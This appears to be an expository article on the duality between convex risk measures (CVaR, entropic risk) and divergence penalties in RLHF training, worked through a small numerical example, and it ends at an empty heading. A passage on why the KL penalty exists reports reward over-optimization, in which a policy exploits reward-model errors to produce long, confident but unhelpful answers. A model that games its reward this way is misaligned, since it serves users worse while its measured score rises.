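# The Duality between Convex Risk Measures and Divergence Penalties in Policy Optimization

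## What are a risk measure and a divergence penalty?

A risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome, such as next year's return on a portfolio, so that a bank or regulator can judge how much capital to hold against it. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied developed convex risk measures in 2002 by relaxing an earlier, stricter definition. A convex risk measure never rises when outcomes improve, and it falls by the amount of any sure gain added. The risk it assigns to a mix of two positions is at most the weighted average of their separate risks.

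A divergence penalty is a term in the training objective of a language model. Engineers subtract it from the reward, and it grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values.

Convex risk measures and divergence-penalized policy optimization come from different fields but have the same mathematical form. Both shift a probability distribution away from a reference distribution to change an average, and a penalty limits the shift. The shift makes the average worse in a risk measure and better in policy optimization.

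### Policies and random rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and the software then draws one at random. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, a *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole output as the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that each episode then has only one step, consisting of one prompt and one output, and that the output does not determine the next prompt.

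For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability that the policy produces output y, and π0(y) is the probability under the *reference model*, the model before this stage of training. A reward r(y) scores each output. The output is random, so its reward is a random variable. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: a good answer A, a useless one B and a harmful one C.

| Output | Reward r | Reference probability π0 |
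|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | −4 | 0.1 |

The mean reward under π0 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.2. A cautious policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0 has the same mean, but it never produces C, whereas π0 produces C for one user in ten. The mean doesn't distinguish the two policies because, under π0, the frequent good answers offset the rare terrible one. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that constrain an expected score, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes it of methods that cap an expected cost, because the cap guarantees nothing about the worst cases.

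Real models have such tails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6% under greedy decoding but reached 63.9% with sampling, so one greedy answer per request could not separate the two models. An automatic judge labelled the outputs, and over 10,000 tries even a small false-alarm rate would inflate the sampled percentages, so they are better evidence that the tail exists than of its exact size. Even a thin tail matters at scale. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, a million queries a day will produce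 one harmful output a day on average.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down r for open-ended text, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates it from human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. They asked people to pick the best of four outputs, but showing two is now common practice.

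The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It sets the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With the rewards above, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and B to C 98% of the time, since σ(4) ≈ 0.98. To fit a reward model, engineers give a language model an extra output that returns a single score, and train the model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over a set of human choices. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

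The formula describes an annotator who perceives each output's latent reward plus random noise with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) and picks whichever output looks better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the model *correctly specified* when people's preferences follow this pattern, which is not guaranteed. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled their own four-way comparisons, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and the hired labellers agreed with them even less often.

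The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to all three rewards changes no predicted choice, and we cannot tell from the data whether A is worth 1 or 11. This does not affect what follows, because a mean and a convex risk measure both shift by the added constant whatever the policy. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling them makes the predicted choices more lopsided, and any setting expressed in units of reward has to change with them.

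### The density ratio and the KL penalty

If training maximized only the learned reward, the best policy in the example would give A every time. The result is worse with real text. Ziegler and colleagues warned that unconstrained optimization of their sentiment reward would produce incoherent text, so they added a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

The penalty depends on the *density ratio* w(y) = π(y)/π0(y), which is how many times as likely an output is under the policy as under the reference model. A policy with probabilities 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 for A, B and C has density ratios 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The average of w under π0 is always 1, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Weighting by w also turns an average under π0 into an average under the policy. For example, the policy's mean reward, 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, equals the average of w × r under π0. Angell and colleagues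 used this identity to estimate rare harms efficiently, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting each sample by a ratio of probabilities.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

For the policy above, with natural logarithms, it is 0.72 log 1.2 + 0.24 log 0.8 + 0.04 log 0.4 ≈ 0.041. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The standard RLHF objective subtracts it from the mean reward:

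J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the policy scores 0.56 − 0.041 ≈ 0.52, compared with 0.2 for the reference model and 0.49 for the policy that always gives A, which has a mean of 1 and a KL of 0.51. At β = 10 the first policy scores only about 0.15, below the reference model's 0.2. For every positive β there is a single best policy, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives in closed form.

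The cautious policy from earlier has a KL of 0.565 from the reference model, so its score is 0.2 − 0.565β, which is below the reference model's 0.2 at any positive β. In this objective, removing C entirely helps only if it raises the mean.

The KL divergence is an average under π, so the penalty splits into one term per output, and J is the mean under π of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)), the *regularized return*. At β = 1, the policy's regularized returns are 0.82 for A, 0.22 for B and −3.08 for C. C's regularized return is a little above its raw reward of −4 because the policy has made C less likely than it was under π0, which makes its penalty term negative.

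### Why the penalty is there

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for a divergence penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit errors in the reward model. Lambert calls the general failure over-optimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while real quality improves at first and then declines. His examples include long, confident but unhelpful answers and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well. A reward model is trained on outputs like those of the reference model π0, so its scores are most reliable near π0.

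Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep outputs varied and, in their style tasks, to keep them coherent and on topic, since annotators judged only style. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so in some experiments the team adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the motivation for the penalty was still not widely understood three years later. The paper emphasizes that the penalty prevents distribution collapse, as with the policy that always gives A.

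KL is one of many divergences. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the *f-divergence* from π0 to π is the average of f(w) under π0. The table gives the f-divergence for five choices of f, using the policy with probabilities 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04.

| Divergence | f(w) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL (also "reverse KL") | w log w | 0.041 |
| Forward KL | −log w | 0.049 |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 0.072 |
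| Total variation | ½\|w − 1\| | 0.120 |
| KL plus chi-squared | w log w + (w − 1)² | 0.113 |

The chi-squared value, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.072. For a small change like this one, the values are within a factor of three of each other. They differ much more when the policy favours an output that the reference model almost never produces. Suppose a fourth output had reference probability 0.0001 and the policy gave it probability 0.1, a density ratio of 1,000. This output alone would add 0.05 to the total variation, 0.69 to the KL divergence and nearly 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

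The difference matters for over-optimization. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that KL does not make training robust enough, because sparse preference data forces the reward model to extrapolate and the policy moves into regions where the extrapolation is wrong. They cite earlier experiments in which the last divergence in the table limited over-optimization more than KL did. Their own contribution is theoretical and does not test that claim.

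### Attitudes to risk

A gamble's *certainty equivalent*, U, is the sure payment that someone would consider just as good as the gamble. For a risk-neutral person, it equals the mean, which is 0.2 for the reference model. It is below the mean for a risk-averse person and above it for a risk-seeking one. A convex risk measure ρ is a certainty equivalent with its sign reversed, ρ = −U, so a larger value means more risk.

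Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For the reference model at τ = 0.1, the worst tenth is all C, so the CVaR is −4. At τ = 0.2, the worst fifth is half C and half B, so the CVaR is −2. At τ = 1, CVaR is the mean. The cautious policy has the same mean as the reference model, but its CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 0.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two formulas for CVaR. The first is the mean of all outcomes at or below the τ-quantile, and the second is the largest value over t of t − (1/τ) E[max(t − r, 0)]. They agree for continuous rewards but can differ for discrete outputs. In the example at τ = 0.2, the quantile is 0, so the first formula includes all of B and returns −1, while the second includes only the worst fifth and returns −2. Only the second is a convex risk measure in general,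 and it is the one Liu and colleagues optimize.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but gives more weight to bad ones. It averages an exponential that grows as the reward falls, at a rate set by the risk aversion θ, then takes a logarithm to convert the result back to units of reward. At θ = 1, the certainty equivalent is −1.79 for the reference model and 0.14 for the cautious policy. As θ approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean reward. A negative θ represents risk-seeking preferences, and at θ = −1 the reference model's certainty equivalent is 0.66.

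Standard RLHF averages the reward, which makes it risk-neutral. Several groups have replaced that average. Liu and colleagues take the CVaR of the regularized return for each prompt and then average over prompts, so the tail they guard against depends on each output's share of the penalty as well as its reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies convex risk measures to a setting in which two policies compete for people's preferences, because two policies can win equally often on average but have very different tails.

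The CVaR of −2 is also the ordinary mean reward under the probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5. An adversary trying to lower the reference model's mean reward might choose these probabilities by shifting weight from A towards C. The first question about any risk-averse objective is which reweighted distribution its adversary picks and what penalty limits that choice. The policy is itself a reweighting of π0 under a penalty, so risk-averse training applies one reweighting on top of another. This raises the second question of when the adversary is equivalent to a change of divergence, so that an ordinary average with a different f would yield the same trained policy, and when no change of divergence can replace it.

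## Why is a convex risk measure a worst case over reweighted distributions?

Every convex risk measure, like CVaR, is a worst case over reweighted distributions. For a random reward X on a finite set of outputs,

ρ(X) = max over q of { E_q[−X] − α(q) },

where q ranges over all probability distributions on the outputs and the penalty function α attaches a cost to each of them. In terms of the certainty equivalent U = −ρ, the same statement is

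U(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + α(q) }.

The formula describes an adversary who chooses q to minimize the mean reward under q plus a penalty α(q). It follows from three axioms about how a risk measure should behave, without assuming an adversary.

### The axioms

Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, interpret ρ(X) as a capital requirement, the smallest sure amount that a bank must add to a position X to make it acceptable to a supervisor. In symbols, the three properties that define a convex risk measure are:

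- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y for every output, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Cash invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m for every sure amount m.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

Cash invariance puts risk in the same units as reward. Expected utility is not cash invariant. With the utility function 1 − e^(−r), the reference model's expected utility is −4.98, and adding one point to each reward raises it to −1.20, a change of 3.78 rather than 1.

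Convexity means that diversification doesn't add risk. The mixture λX + (1 − λ)Y averages two reward functions output by output, rather than choosing randomly between two policies. Value at risk, which banks use widely, is not convex. At level 0.3, it is the smallest amount that, once added, leaves at most a 30% chance of a negative result. Suppose one reward function gives −4 to B, another gives −4 to C, and each gives 0 to all other outputs. Under π0, B has probability 0.3 and C has probability 0.1, so both reward functions have a value at risk of 0. Their average gives −2 to both B and C, which together have probability 0.4, so its value at risk is 2. Value at risk also ignores the size of rare losses. At level 0.1, the reference model's value at risk is 0 whether C scores −4 or −4,000.

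A convex risk measure is *coherent* if it also satisfies positive homogeneity, ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0, so that doubling every reward doubles the risk. CVaR satisfies this condition, and doubling the rewards in the reference model moves its CVaR at τ = 0.2 from −2 to −4. Entropic risk doesn't satisfy it, since the same doubling at θ = 1 moves the certainty equivalent from −1.79 to −5.70, more than tripling its magnitude. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, dropped the condition because the risk of a financial position may grow faster than its size, for example when a very large holding is hard to sell.

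Some authors apply ρ to losses instead of rewards, which reverses both the direction of monotonicity and the sign in cash invariance. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) mixes the two conventions by pairing monotonicity for rewards with the cash invariance rule for losses, ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. These conflict because monotonicity for rewards means a sure gain c > 0 cannot increase the risk, while the other rule increases it by c. The paper's worst-case formula has the correct sign.

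### Where the theorem came from

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed the four conditions and showed that sets of scenarios give measures that satisfy them. A coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, with no penalty. Peter Huber had already proved the same representation for finite sets of scenarios in robust statistics, where he called such functionals upper expectations.

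Three groups independently extended the result to convex risk measures. David Heath stated it for finite sets, Föllmer and Schied proved it for finite sets and for bounded random variables on general probability spaces, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, derived it from duality theory and linked it to pricing rules. Economists reached a similar formula by relaxing the axioms of expected utility. Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007) explain in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did this for people who do not know the true probabilities, and arrived at a worst case over a set of distributions. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini relaxed the axioms further and arrived at a worst case with a penalty.

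In that literature each q is an alternative hypothesis about the world, and a small penalty means the hypothesis is worth taking seriously. This reading fits language models less well, because an engineer with access to the model can compute π0(y) for any output, including C. The weights q then express only how much a bad output should count. The theorem holds under either reading.

### Proof on a finite set

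If there are n possible outputs, X is a list of n numbers X₁, …, Xₙ. Then ρ is a finite convex function on n-dimensional space, so it is continuous.

A continuous convex function is the upper envelope of the planes that touch it from below. This is the Fenchel-Moreau theorem, and it gives

ρ(X) = sup over q of { −Σ qᵢXᵢ − α(q) }, with α(q) = sup over X of { −Σ qᵢXᵢ − ρ(X) }.

The function α is the *convex conjugate* of ρ, up to the minus sign on q. Its value α(q) is how far down the plane with slope −q must move to stay below the graph of ρ. Conjugating a second time recovers ρ. So far q can be any list of n numbers, including negative ones, and the other two axioms are needed to rule out the lists that are not probability distributions.

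Suppose some qᵢ is negative. Take a reward function that gives output i a large reward s and every other output 0. By monotonicity, its risk is at most ρ(0), so the expression inside the formula for α(q) is at least |qᵢ|s − ρ(0). This bound grows without limit as s grows, so α(q) = ∞. The list q therefore never attains the supremum, and we only need to consider lists whose weights are all nonnegative.

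A reward function that gives every output the same amount m has risk ρ(0) − m by cash invariance, so the expression inside α(q) equals m(1 − Σ qᵢ) − ρ(0). If the weights do not sum to one, a large positive or negative m makes this expression arbitrarily large, so α(q) is again infinite and only probability distributions remain.

The set of probability distributions on n outputs is closed and bounded, and α is lower semicontinuous (its value cannot jump up at a limit), so some q attains the supremum. Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019) use this argument in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning* to write the formula with a maximum. Conversely, any formula of this form defines a convex risk measure, because E_q[−X] − α(q) is monotone, cash-invariant and convex in X for each fixed q, and taking the supremum over q preserves all three properties.

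The proof also shows that the adversary's weights are the slopes of U, so q(y) is the rate at which the certainty equivalent rises with the reward of output y. Monotonicity makes these slopes nonnegative, and cash invariance makes them sum to one. In the example, the entropic adversary at θ = 1 gives C a weight of 0.91, so raising C's reward from −4 to −3.9 raises the entropic certainty equivalent by 0.09. The same change raises the CVaR at τ = 0.2 by 0.05, because C's weight there is 0.5.

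### The minimal penalty

Call a reward function *acceptable* if ρ(X) ≤ 0, meaning that it needs no extra sure reward. The set of acceptable reward functions determines ρ, since ρ(X) is the smallest m for which X + m is acceptable. It also determines the penalty:

α(q) = sup over acceptable X of E_q[−X].

The proof defines α(q) as the supremum of E_q[−X] over acceptable X, which equals the supremum of E_q[−X] − ρ(X) over all X. If X is acceptable, then ρ(X) ≤ 0, so E_q[−X] − ρ(X) is at least E_q[−X], and the supremum over all X is at least as large as the one over acceptable X. The reverse inequality holds because, for any X, the position X + ρ(X) is acceptable and its expected loss under q is E_q[−X] − ρ(X).

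The penalty for q is therefore the largest expected loss under q among all reward functions that are acceptable under the risk measure. If an acceptable reward function has a large expected loss under q, the penalty for q must be at least as large, because otherwise the worst-case formula would make that reward function unacceptable.

This α is the smallest penalty that represents ρ. If another penalty α′ also represents ρ, then α′(q) ≥ E_q[−X] − ρ(X) for every X, so α′(q) ≥ α(q). Larger penalties can give the same risk measure. For example, let U be the smaller of the means under π0 and (0, 0.5, 0.5). We can represent U by giving these two distributions zero penalty and forbidding all others. The half-and-half mixture (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) always has a mean between the two, so giving it zero penalty as well doesn't change U. The minimal penalty is zero on the whole line segment between the two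 distributions. Chouzenoux and colleagues state that the minimal penalty is the only one that is both convex and lower semicontinuous, so two such penalties give the same risk measure only if they are equal.

### Entropic risk and the KL divergence

For entropic risk, an acceptable reward function is one with E_π0[exp(−θX)] ≤ 1. Its penalty function takes three lines to derive. For any q and any acceptable X, Jensen's inequality (the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean) gives

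E_q[−θX − log(q/π0)] ≤ log E_q[exp(−θX) π0/q] ≤ log E_π0[exp(−θX)] ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is θE_q[−X] − KL(q‖π0), so the expected loss E_q[−X] is at most KL(q‖π0)/θ. The reward function X = −(1/θ) log(q/π0) reaches this bound, so the penalty function is KL(q‖π0)/θ.

For q = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and θ = 1, the acceptable reward function with the largest expected loss under q gives −0.51 to B, −1.61 to C and an arbitrarily large reward to A, which has probability zero under q. That loss is 1.06, the KL divergence of q from π0.

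Substituting the penalty into the worst-case formula gives

−(1/θ) log E_π0[exp(−θr)] = min over q of { E_q[r] + KL(q‖π0)/θ }.

This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which probabilists usually write as log E_π0[exp(Z)] = max over q of { E_q[Z] − KL(q‖π0) }. Setting Z = r/β instead of Z = −θr turns the maximization into KL-penalized RLHF, where q is the policy instead of the adversary's distribution.

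The minimizing q is proportional to the reference probability times exp(−θr). At θ = 1 the products are 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 for C. They sum to 5.98, which gives q ≈ (0.04, 0.05, 0.91). The mean reward under this distribution is −3.61, the KL penalty is 1.83, and their sum is the certainty equivalent of −1.79. The CVaR adversary's choice, (0, 0.5, 0.5), has a smaller penalty of 1.06 but lowers the mean only to −2, so its total is −0.94, higher than the entropic adversary's −1.79.

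Föllmer and Knispel cite a theorem of Bruno de Finetti showing that entropic risk is also, apart from a limiting case, the only monetary risk measure that equals minus a certainty equivalent. If U satisfies u(U) = E[u(r)] for some continuous, strictly increasing utility function u, and −U is monotone and cash-invariant, then −U is entropic risk or, in the limiting case, minus the mean.

### Coherence leaves a set of distributions

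Positive homogeneity forces every penalty to be zero or infinity. As X ranges over all reward functions, so does λX for any λ > 0. Replacing X with λX in the definition of α and using ρ(λX) = λρ(X) gives

α(q) = sup over X of { λE_q[−X] − λρ(X) } = λα(q).

If ρ is coherent, α(q) equals every positive multiple of itself, so it must be 0 or ∞, since α(q) ≥ −ρ(0) rules out −∞. The adversary can therefore use some distributions without penalty and cannot use the rest, which makes U(X) the smallest mean over the permitted distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that, for this reason, minimizing a worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions is directly linked to minimizing a coherent risk measure.

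For CVaR, the permitted set is every q with q(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1/τ. At τ = 0.2, the adversary can make each output at most five times as likely. This limits C to a probability of 0.5 but doesn't constrain A or B, whose limits of 3 and 1.5 exceed 1. To minimize the mean, the adversary puts 0.5 on C, the worst output, and the remaining 0.5 on B, the next worst. This gives q = (0, 0.5, 0.5), with a mean of −2.

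Doubling all the scores doesn't change the CVaR adversary's weights, so τ can stay the same. For the entropic adversary at θ = 1, doubling the scores raises the weight on C from 0.91 to 0.999, and halving θ restores the old weights.

### Infinite outcome sets

The proof used continuity, which holds automatically on a finite set but is an extra assumption on an infinite one. Föllmer and Schied showed that a convex risk measure on bounded random variables has a worst-case formula over ordinary probability distributions exactly when it is *continuous from above*, meaning that ρ(Xₖ) increases to ρ(X) whenever Xₖ decreases to X. This is equivalent to the *Fatou property*, which requires that ρ(X) ≤ lim inf ρ(Xₖ) whenever a uniformly bounded sequence Xₖ converges to X in probability.

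A risk measure can satisfy all four axioms without being a worst case over probability distributions. Let the outputs be texts of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no maximum, and let ρ(X) be the limit superior of −X as the length grows. This ρ satisfies the axioms but depends only on extremely long texts. Let Xₖ be 1 for texts longer than k and 0 for the rest. Each Xₖ has a risk of −1, but the sequence decreases to 0, which has a risk of 0. To represent ρ, the adversary would have to put all its weight on texts of infinite length, and no probability distribution over finite texts can do that.

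A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so the finite theorem covers it. For infinite sets, Föllmer and colleagues state that a worst-case q exists for every bounded reward exactly when ρ is also continuous for increasing sequences. They also state that, on the standard probability spaces used in practice, continuity from above holds automatically for any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the reward. When the reward is unbounded, entropic risk is infinite if the reward's lower tail is so heavy that exp(−θr) has no finite mean.

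### Divergence penalties and optimized certainty equivalents

The KL penalty is one case of a large family. Let the penalty be any f-divergence of q from π0, with f(1) = 0, and write w = q/π0 for the adversary's density ratio. The certainty equivalent is then

U(r) = min over w ≥ 0 with E_π0[w] = 1 of E_π0[w r + f(w)].

The constraint E_π0[w] = 1 ties the outputs together. A Lagrange multiplier t, which acts as a price on total weight, separates them. Adding t(1 − E_π0[w]) to the objective and exchanging the minimum and the maximum, as convex duality permits here, gives

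U(r) = max over t of { t + E_π0[ min over w ≥ 0 of (w(r − t) + f(w)) ] }.

The inner minimum depends on each output separately. Call it u(r − t). In terms of the convex conjugate f*(s) = sup over w ≥ 0 of { sw − f(w) },

u(z) = −f*(−z) and U(r) = max over t of { t + E_π0[u(r − t)] }.

This is the optimized certainty equivalent, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in 1986, before the axioms existed, as a criterion for decisions based on a utility function. *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) showed that its negative is a convex risk measure and used duality to connect it to f-divergences. In Föllmer and Knispel's economic interpretation, someone with an uncertain future income r takes a sure amount t now, keeps the uncertain remainder r − t, and chooses t to maximize the total value.

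The function u is concave and increasing, like a utility function. The adversary can always choose w = 1 without penalty, so u(z) ≤ z and U never exceeds the mean reward. At the best t, the adversary's density ratio for output y is u′(r(y) − t), the marginal utility of reward at that output. Outputs with low rewards have high marginal utility, so the adversary makes them more likely.

For CVaR, f is 0 up to 1/τ and infinite beyond it, so the conjugate gives u(z) = min(z, 0)/τ. The quantity maximized over t is then t − (1/τ)E[max(t − r, 0)], as in the second formula of Liu and colleagues. In the example with τ = 0.2, the best t is 0, which gives 0 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 = −2.

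A convenient choice for entropic risk is f(w) = (w log w − w + 1)/θ. The extra term (1 − w)/θ averages to zero, so the divergence is still KL/θ. The conjugate gives u(z) = (1 − e^(−θz))/θ, and the best t is the certainty equivalent, which is −1.79 at θ = 1.

### Chi-squared and mean-variance

A chi-squared penalty κE_π0[(w − 1)²] gives a familiar rule from portfolio theory. If no reward is more than 2κ above the mean, the certainty equivalent is

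U(r) = E[r] − Var(r)/(4κ).

The best t is the mean, and the adversary's density ratio, 1 − (r − E[r])/(2κ), decreases linearly with the reward. In the example, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 2.16. At κ = 1 the density ratios are 0.6, 1.1 and 3.1, so q = (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) and U = 0.2 − 0.54 = −0.34. The chi-squared adversary moves much less weight to C than the entropic one because the penalty on a density ratio w grows quadratically.

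The condition on large rewards matters because the mean minus a multiple of the variance isn't monotone, so lowering a reward can raise the score. Let κ = 0.25, so that the rule is the mean minus the variance. The reference model scores 0.2 − 2.16 = −1.96. If A's reward falls from 1 to 0, the mean drops to −0.4, but the variance drops to 1.44, and the score rises to −1.84.

This happens because the linear formula gives A a density ratio of −0.6, and a probability can't be negative. Under the constraint w ≥ 0, the adversary gives A zero weight and uses q = (0, 0.15, 0.85). The certainty equivalent is then −1.825 with the good answer and −1.84 without it, which is the right order. Chouzenoux and colleagues include this truncation in their list of conjugates. For f(w) = (w − 1)², they give f*(s) = s + s²/4 when s ≥ −2 and f*(s) = −1 below that.

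The table matches each measure to its penalty and gives the adversary's choice for the reference model.

| Risk measure | Penalty α(q) | Adversary's density ratio q/π0 | Weights on A, B, C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 if q = π0, otherwise ∞ | 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared, κ = 1 | κE_π0[(q/π0 − 1)²] | max(0, 1 + (t − r)/(2κ)) | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | −0.34 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | KL(q‖π0)/θ | exp(−θr)/E_π0[exp(−θr)] | 0.04, 0.05, 0.91 | −1.79 |
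| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 0 if q/π0 ≤ 1/τ, otherwise ∞ | 1/τ below the quantile, 0 above it, the remainder at it | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | −2.00 |
| Optimized certainty equivalent | E_π0[f(q/π0)] | u′(r − t) | depends on f | depends on f |
| Worst output | 0 for every q | all weight on the lowest reward | 0, 0, 1 | −4.00 |

All the measures in the table are optimized certainty equivalents if we allow f to take the value infinity and, for the worst output, to be zero everywhere. But f-divergence penalties do not cover every convex risk measure. Föllmer and Knispel present a more general result, which Shigeo Kusuoka proved for the coherent case. If no single outcome has positive probability, any convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the reward is a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions, with a penalty on the choice of weights.

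### A penalty is not a budget

So far the entropic adversary could choose any q and pay for it. We could instead give it a fixed budget, allowing every q with KL(q‖π0) ≤ c for free and no others. The result is

U_c(r) = min over q with KL(q‖π0) ≤ c of E_q[r].

The permitted distributions form a KL ball around π0. The measure is the worst case over this ball, with no penalty on the distributions inside it, so it is coherent. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it as *entropic value at risk*, and Föllmer and Knispel call it the coherent entropic risk measure. A KL ball is not an f-divergence penalty, because it limits the sum of the outputs' contributions, while an f-divergence penalizes each output separately.

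The two versions are nevertheless related by a Lagrange multiplier. Writing U_θ for the entropic certainty equivalent, Föllmer and Knispel show that

U_c(r) = max over θ > 0 of { U_θ(r) − c/θ }.

If the budget c is too small to allow all the weight on the worst outputs, the adversary uses the exponential weights of entropic risk, with θ chosen so that the KL divergence equals c. For the reference model and c = log 5 ≈ 1.61, θ is 0.88, the weights are (0.06, 0.08, 0.86), and U_c = −3.38.

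A KL budget of log 5 makes entropic value at risk comparable to CVaR at τ = 0.2. If no density ratio exceeds 5, then no log ratio exceeds log 5, and neither does their average, the KL divergence. The KL budget therefore allows every distribution that the CVaR adversary can use, so entropic value at risk at c = −log τ is always at least as pessimistic as CVaR at τ. Here the gap is large, with entropic value at risk at −3.38 and CVaR at −2, because under the KL budget the adversary can make C 8.6 times as likely as long as the average log ratio stays within the limit.

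The multiplier depends on the reward. If we double every reward, the permitted distributions stay the same, so the adversary keeps its weights, U_c doubles to −6.77, and the matching θ halves to 0.44. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (Dommel and Pichler, 2020) obtains the same effect for general divergences. Its formula resembles the optimized certainty equivalent but has a second variable, a scale that adjusts to each random variable and makes the measure coherent.

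A fixed θ and a fixed radius c therefore represent different preferences, and no choice of c can make them agree everywhere. On the reference model, a radius of about 0.56 makes the budgeted measure match entropic risk at θ = 1, with both at −1.79. When we double the rewards, the budgeted certainty equivalent becomes −3.58 and the entropic one −5.70. Someone with the fixed radius would then prefer the doubled gamble to a sure reward of −4.5, while someone with the fixed θ would take the sure reward. Even before the doubling, when the two measures have the same value, the budgeted adversary gives C a weight of 0.51 and the penalized adversary gives it 0.91.

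Entropic risk and a fixed KL budget also differ over many independent outputs. Suppose the model answers n times and only the total reward counts. Entropic risk adds up over independent rewards, so the certainty equivalent per answer stays at −1.79 for every n. With a fixed KL budget c for the whole batch, Föllmer and Knispel show that it rises towards the mean as n grows, and that the remaining gap is approximately σ√(2c/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one reward. In the example, σ is 1.47, so at c = log 5 and n = 10,000 the gap is about 0.026 and each answer is worth about 0.17, close to the risk-neutral 0.2. The same budget has a large effect on a single answer, but here the adversary must spread its 1.61 of KL divergence over all 10,000.

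## What attitude to risk does a divergence penalty on the policy already express?

A divergence penalty on the policy expresses a risk-seeking attitude towards the reference model's rewards. One change of sign in the worst-case formula shows this. For any penalty function α, the risk of the reversed reward −r is

ρ(−r) = max over q of { E_q[r] − α(q) }.

Set α(q) = βD(q‖π0), where D is any divergence, and write π for q. The right-hand side is then the training objective at its best policy:

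V(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − βD(π‖π0) } = ρ(−r).

The policy takes the adversary's place in the formula, with the same penalty, but it maximizes mean reward instead of minimizing it. The penalty is zero at π = π0, so V is never below the reference model's mean reward, whereas the certainty equivalent U under the same penalty is never above it. V is a risk-seeking person's certainty equivalent for a random output of π0. The objective is risk-seeking only towards π0's rewards, and it is risk-neutral towards the trained policy's own rewards.

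Some researchers seek the optimism deliberately. Runyu Zhang, Na Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study cooperating agents, which tend to settle for a mediocre joint plan because their partners are unreliable while learning. They score each agent's current policy by the best reward it could earn by deviating, minus a penalty for the deviation, and prove that this score is a convex risk measure of the negated reward. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) expresses both attitudes in one formula for costs under a KL penalty, where minimizing over distributions is risk-seeking and maximizing is risk-averse.

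### The KL penalty

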